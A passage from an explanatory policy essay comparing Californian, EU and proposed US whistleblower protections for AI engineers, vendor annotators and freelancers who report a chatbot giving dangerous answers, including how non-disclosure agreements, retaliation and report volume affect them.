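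The annotator is therefore protected if she reports the developer's false statement, but not if she reports the danger she has seen. To recognise the statement as false, she has to know whose model she is rating and what its developer has published, but vendors often hide the client's name. The general law also covers reports to someone with authority over her, or to another employee who can investigate. An engineer at the client is probably neither, though he may be best placed to fix the model.

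All this applies only if she is an employee. The general law doesn't protect independent contractors, and most marketplace workers are officially classified as contractors. The lawsuits over misclassification could therefore decide who has whistleblower rights as well as who gets overtime.

### The wider bill that California rejected

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The version in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have barred developers and their contractors from retaliating against employees who told the attorney general or the labour commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if nobody had broken a law. It counted contractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they helped to assess or manage such risks, so a freelancer who rated only tone might not have qualified.

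The bill would also have required developers to let employees of contractors and subcontractors use their anonymous internal channel, with the same protection as the developers' own staff. A vendor's annotator could have reported the instructions directly to the developer, which would have had to update her every month and keep the record for seven years, longer than her contract would have lasted and probably longer than her vendor's.

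SB 53 kept the anonymous channel and monthly updates for large developers, whose directors must see the reports every quarter. But only covered employees have an explicit right to use the channel. An analysis for the California Legislature describes an earlier draft of SB 53 as protecting "employees and contractors", so legislators removed contractors while revising the bill.

Core staff had publicly campaigned for protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a letter from current and former employees of leading AI companies. Its opening pages include no comparable statement from annotators, though this doesn't explain why the final law left them out.

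### The freelancer in France

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers self-employed people, former workers, job applicants and anyone working under the direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A directive sets minimum standards that each country puts into its own law, so French law would decide the details of the freelancer's case.

To be protected under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a worker has to report a breach of EU law, or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the directive to infringements of that act. Protection against retaliation for reporting those infringements began on 2 August 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, the European Commission had said that the directive could already cover some AI matters, such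 as product safety and privacy, before then.

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If this developer knows about the instructions and plans to release the chatbot in Europe anyway, the freelancer has good grounds to suspect a breach. The directive covers breaches that are very likely to happen, so she can report it before the release. Her position would be weaker if the developer used the model only internally. In their guide for potential whistleblowers in AI, Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the law covers risks from internal use alone.

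She can go straight to a public authority. The directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal channel, but they only have to open it to their own workers, not to freelancers or suppliers' staff. She can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. The release is a week away, so she has a plausible case for going immediately.

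The directive's list of possible retaliation suits precarious work unusually well because it includes blacklisting, loss of business, early termination of a contract for services and failure to renew a temporary contract. If the freelancer shows that she made a report and then suffered such harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the company must prove that it had other good grounds. In California, the worker must first show a link between the report and the harm.

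### The annotator in Kenya

The directive names suppliers' workers without specifying where they must be, but according to Koivula and Koch, it covers someone outside the EU only if EU law governs their contract. An annotator with an ordinary contract at a Nairobi vendor would not qualify. California's laws would not help her either, because they protect people employed under Californian contracts. Her protection against dismissal depends on Kenyan law.

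She may still be able to report through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, an anonymous inbox for people professionally connected to AI developers. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, says contractors and suppliers can use it. The Commission's AI Office could then question the developer about the instructions, but it could not get her job back. Her main protection would be anonymity, which is fragile if her employer starts looking for the source, as Sama allegedly did.

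### The proposed federal law

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so a worker could probably report the paracetamol overdose too. A worker who won her case would get her job back and twice her lost pay.

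But the bill has the same gap as California's general law. It defines the employer as whoever pays the worker, and protects internal reports only to people at that employer. A vendor's annotator could safely tell her own manager or a member of Congress, but the bill doesn't clearly cover a message to the developer's engineers. There is also no obvious remedy if the developer responds to her report by cancelling the vendor's contract.

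Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and 22 organisations later wrote in support, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us' page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists no later action. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

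The table compares the four workers' protection for reporting the nerve agent instructions.

| Worker | California's laws | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU directive | US bill (as introduced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer in California | Yes, if a covered employee; otherwise only for the false statement | Yes | Only if EU law governs her contract | Yes |
| Vendor's annotator in California | Only for the false statement, and only if an employee | Yes | Only if EU law governs her contract | Yes |
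| Freelancer in France | No | Unclear | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | Unclear, because she works abroad |
| Vendor's annotator in Kenya | No | Unclear | Only if EU law governs her contract | Unclear, because she works abroad |

### What a non-disclosure agreement can forbid

A non-disclosure agreement can forbid all four workers to give the instructions to a competitor or discuss the unreleased chatbot with friends, but at least some of them can still lawfully go to the authorities. SB 53 bars a developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Under the directive, a worker isn't liable for breaking a secrecy clause if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach, and no contract can waive this protection. The US bill would also prohibit waivers, including agreements that require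 workers to go through private arbitration first.

Talking to the press is riskier in California. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. So the engineer could break her agreement by giving a newspaper the same transcript she may safely send to the attorney general.

Many workers won't know which disclosures are protected. A Mercor contractor who is allowed to describe her job only in general terms could easily conclude that she can't name the client to a regulator either. Vendors could prevent this misunderstanding by stating in the agreement that nothing in it restricts reports to public authorities. SB 53 requires developers to explain its protections only to covered employees.

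Core staff have had trouble with such agreements too. In 2024 OpenAI acknowledged that its exit documents had allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign, and it released most former staff from their promises not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's equity. According to a press release from his office, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Sam Altman that year about allegedly illegal non-disclosure terms. The departing employees had valuable shares at stake, but they also knew whom they had worked for and could attract a senator's attention. Annotators usually have no equity at stake, but they may lose access to further tasks.

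### Using the right

A worker who loses access to the system may also lose her evidence. xAI's tutors lost access as soon as the company dismissed them. Koivula and Koch advise potential whistleblowers to plan for this, keep a dated record of events and get legal advice before disclosing anything. For preserving evidence, a photo taken with a personal phone is generally safer than a screenshot on a work computer. This is sensible, but a freelancer whose own laptop runs the vendor's monitoring software has no separate work computer, and her photo might include a user's private conversation.

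Proving retaliation is also hard when work can stop at any time. Suppose the French freelancer reports the instructions and her tasks disappear two days later. If the marketplace paused the project for all 500 people on it, it can cite the pause as the reason. If she alone lost access, the presumption in the directive should help her considerably. But she needs to know whether the others lost access too, and on some projects workers can't message one another. She would probably also have to reveal that she made the report, giving up the anonymity that had protected her.

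None of these routes is fast enough to stop a release planned for next week. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office has seven working days to acknowledge a report and fourteen to say whether the matter is within its remit. Feedback on any action can take three months. California's attorney general might act sooner, but LawAI says the office has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The labour commissioner's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, which is 0.002 per cent of $500 million, the yearly revenue above which SB 53 treats a developer as large. Damages in a lawsuit could be a stronger deterrent.

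### The case for narrower coverage

According to LawAI, one advantage of SB 53's limited scope is that people responsible for managing serious risks can make better-informed reports. An engineer can find out whether a model's nerve agent instructions would work and whether a colleague has already fixed the problem. An annotator may unknowingly be looking at an old version of the model, or at a dangerous answer that the developer requested to train a filter.

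The number of reports could also be a problem. Some OpenAI projects may have more than 10,000 contractors. If 2 per cent of them sent a report each year and each report took five hours to check, the 200 reports would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. If 1 in 20 revealed something serious, each useful warning would take 100 hours of checking. A large developer could easily provide the staff for this, but a public authority that receives reports about every developer, and may not employ a chemist, would find it harder.

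The directive lets countries allow their authorities to close clearly minor cases, put serious ones first and close repetitive reports that add nothing new to a concluded case. The last power needs care in AI cases. If forty annotators independently report the same rare answer, their reports together show that it isn't a one-off, which an authority that reads only the first report would miss.

Wider coverage also gives more people a legal reason to copy confidential material. A competitor could place someone among thousands of contractors to collect prompts that make a model fail. User privacy is also a concern because Project Lily's reviewers see summaries of people's earlier conversations, and including one in a report exposes someone who never agreed to be part of a dispute.

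These are good reasons to control what a report contains and who receives it. The directive forbids authorities to use trade secrets beyond what they need to follow up on a report, and requires the deletion of plainly irrelevant personal data. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The same safeguards could apply to annotators' reports. An annotator who sends the attorney general one transcript, with the user's details removed, reveals much less than an engineer could by describing how the developer trained the model.
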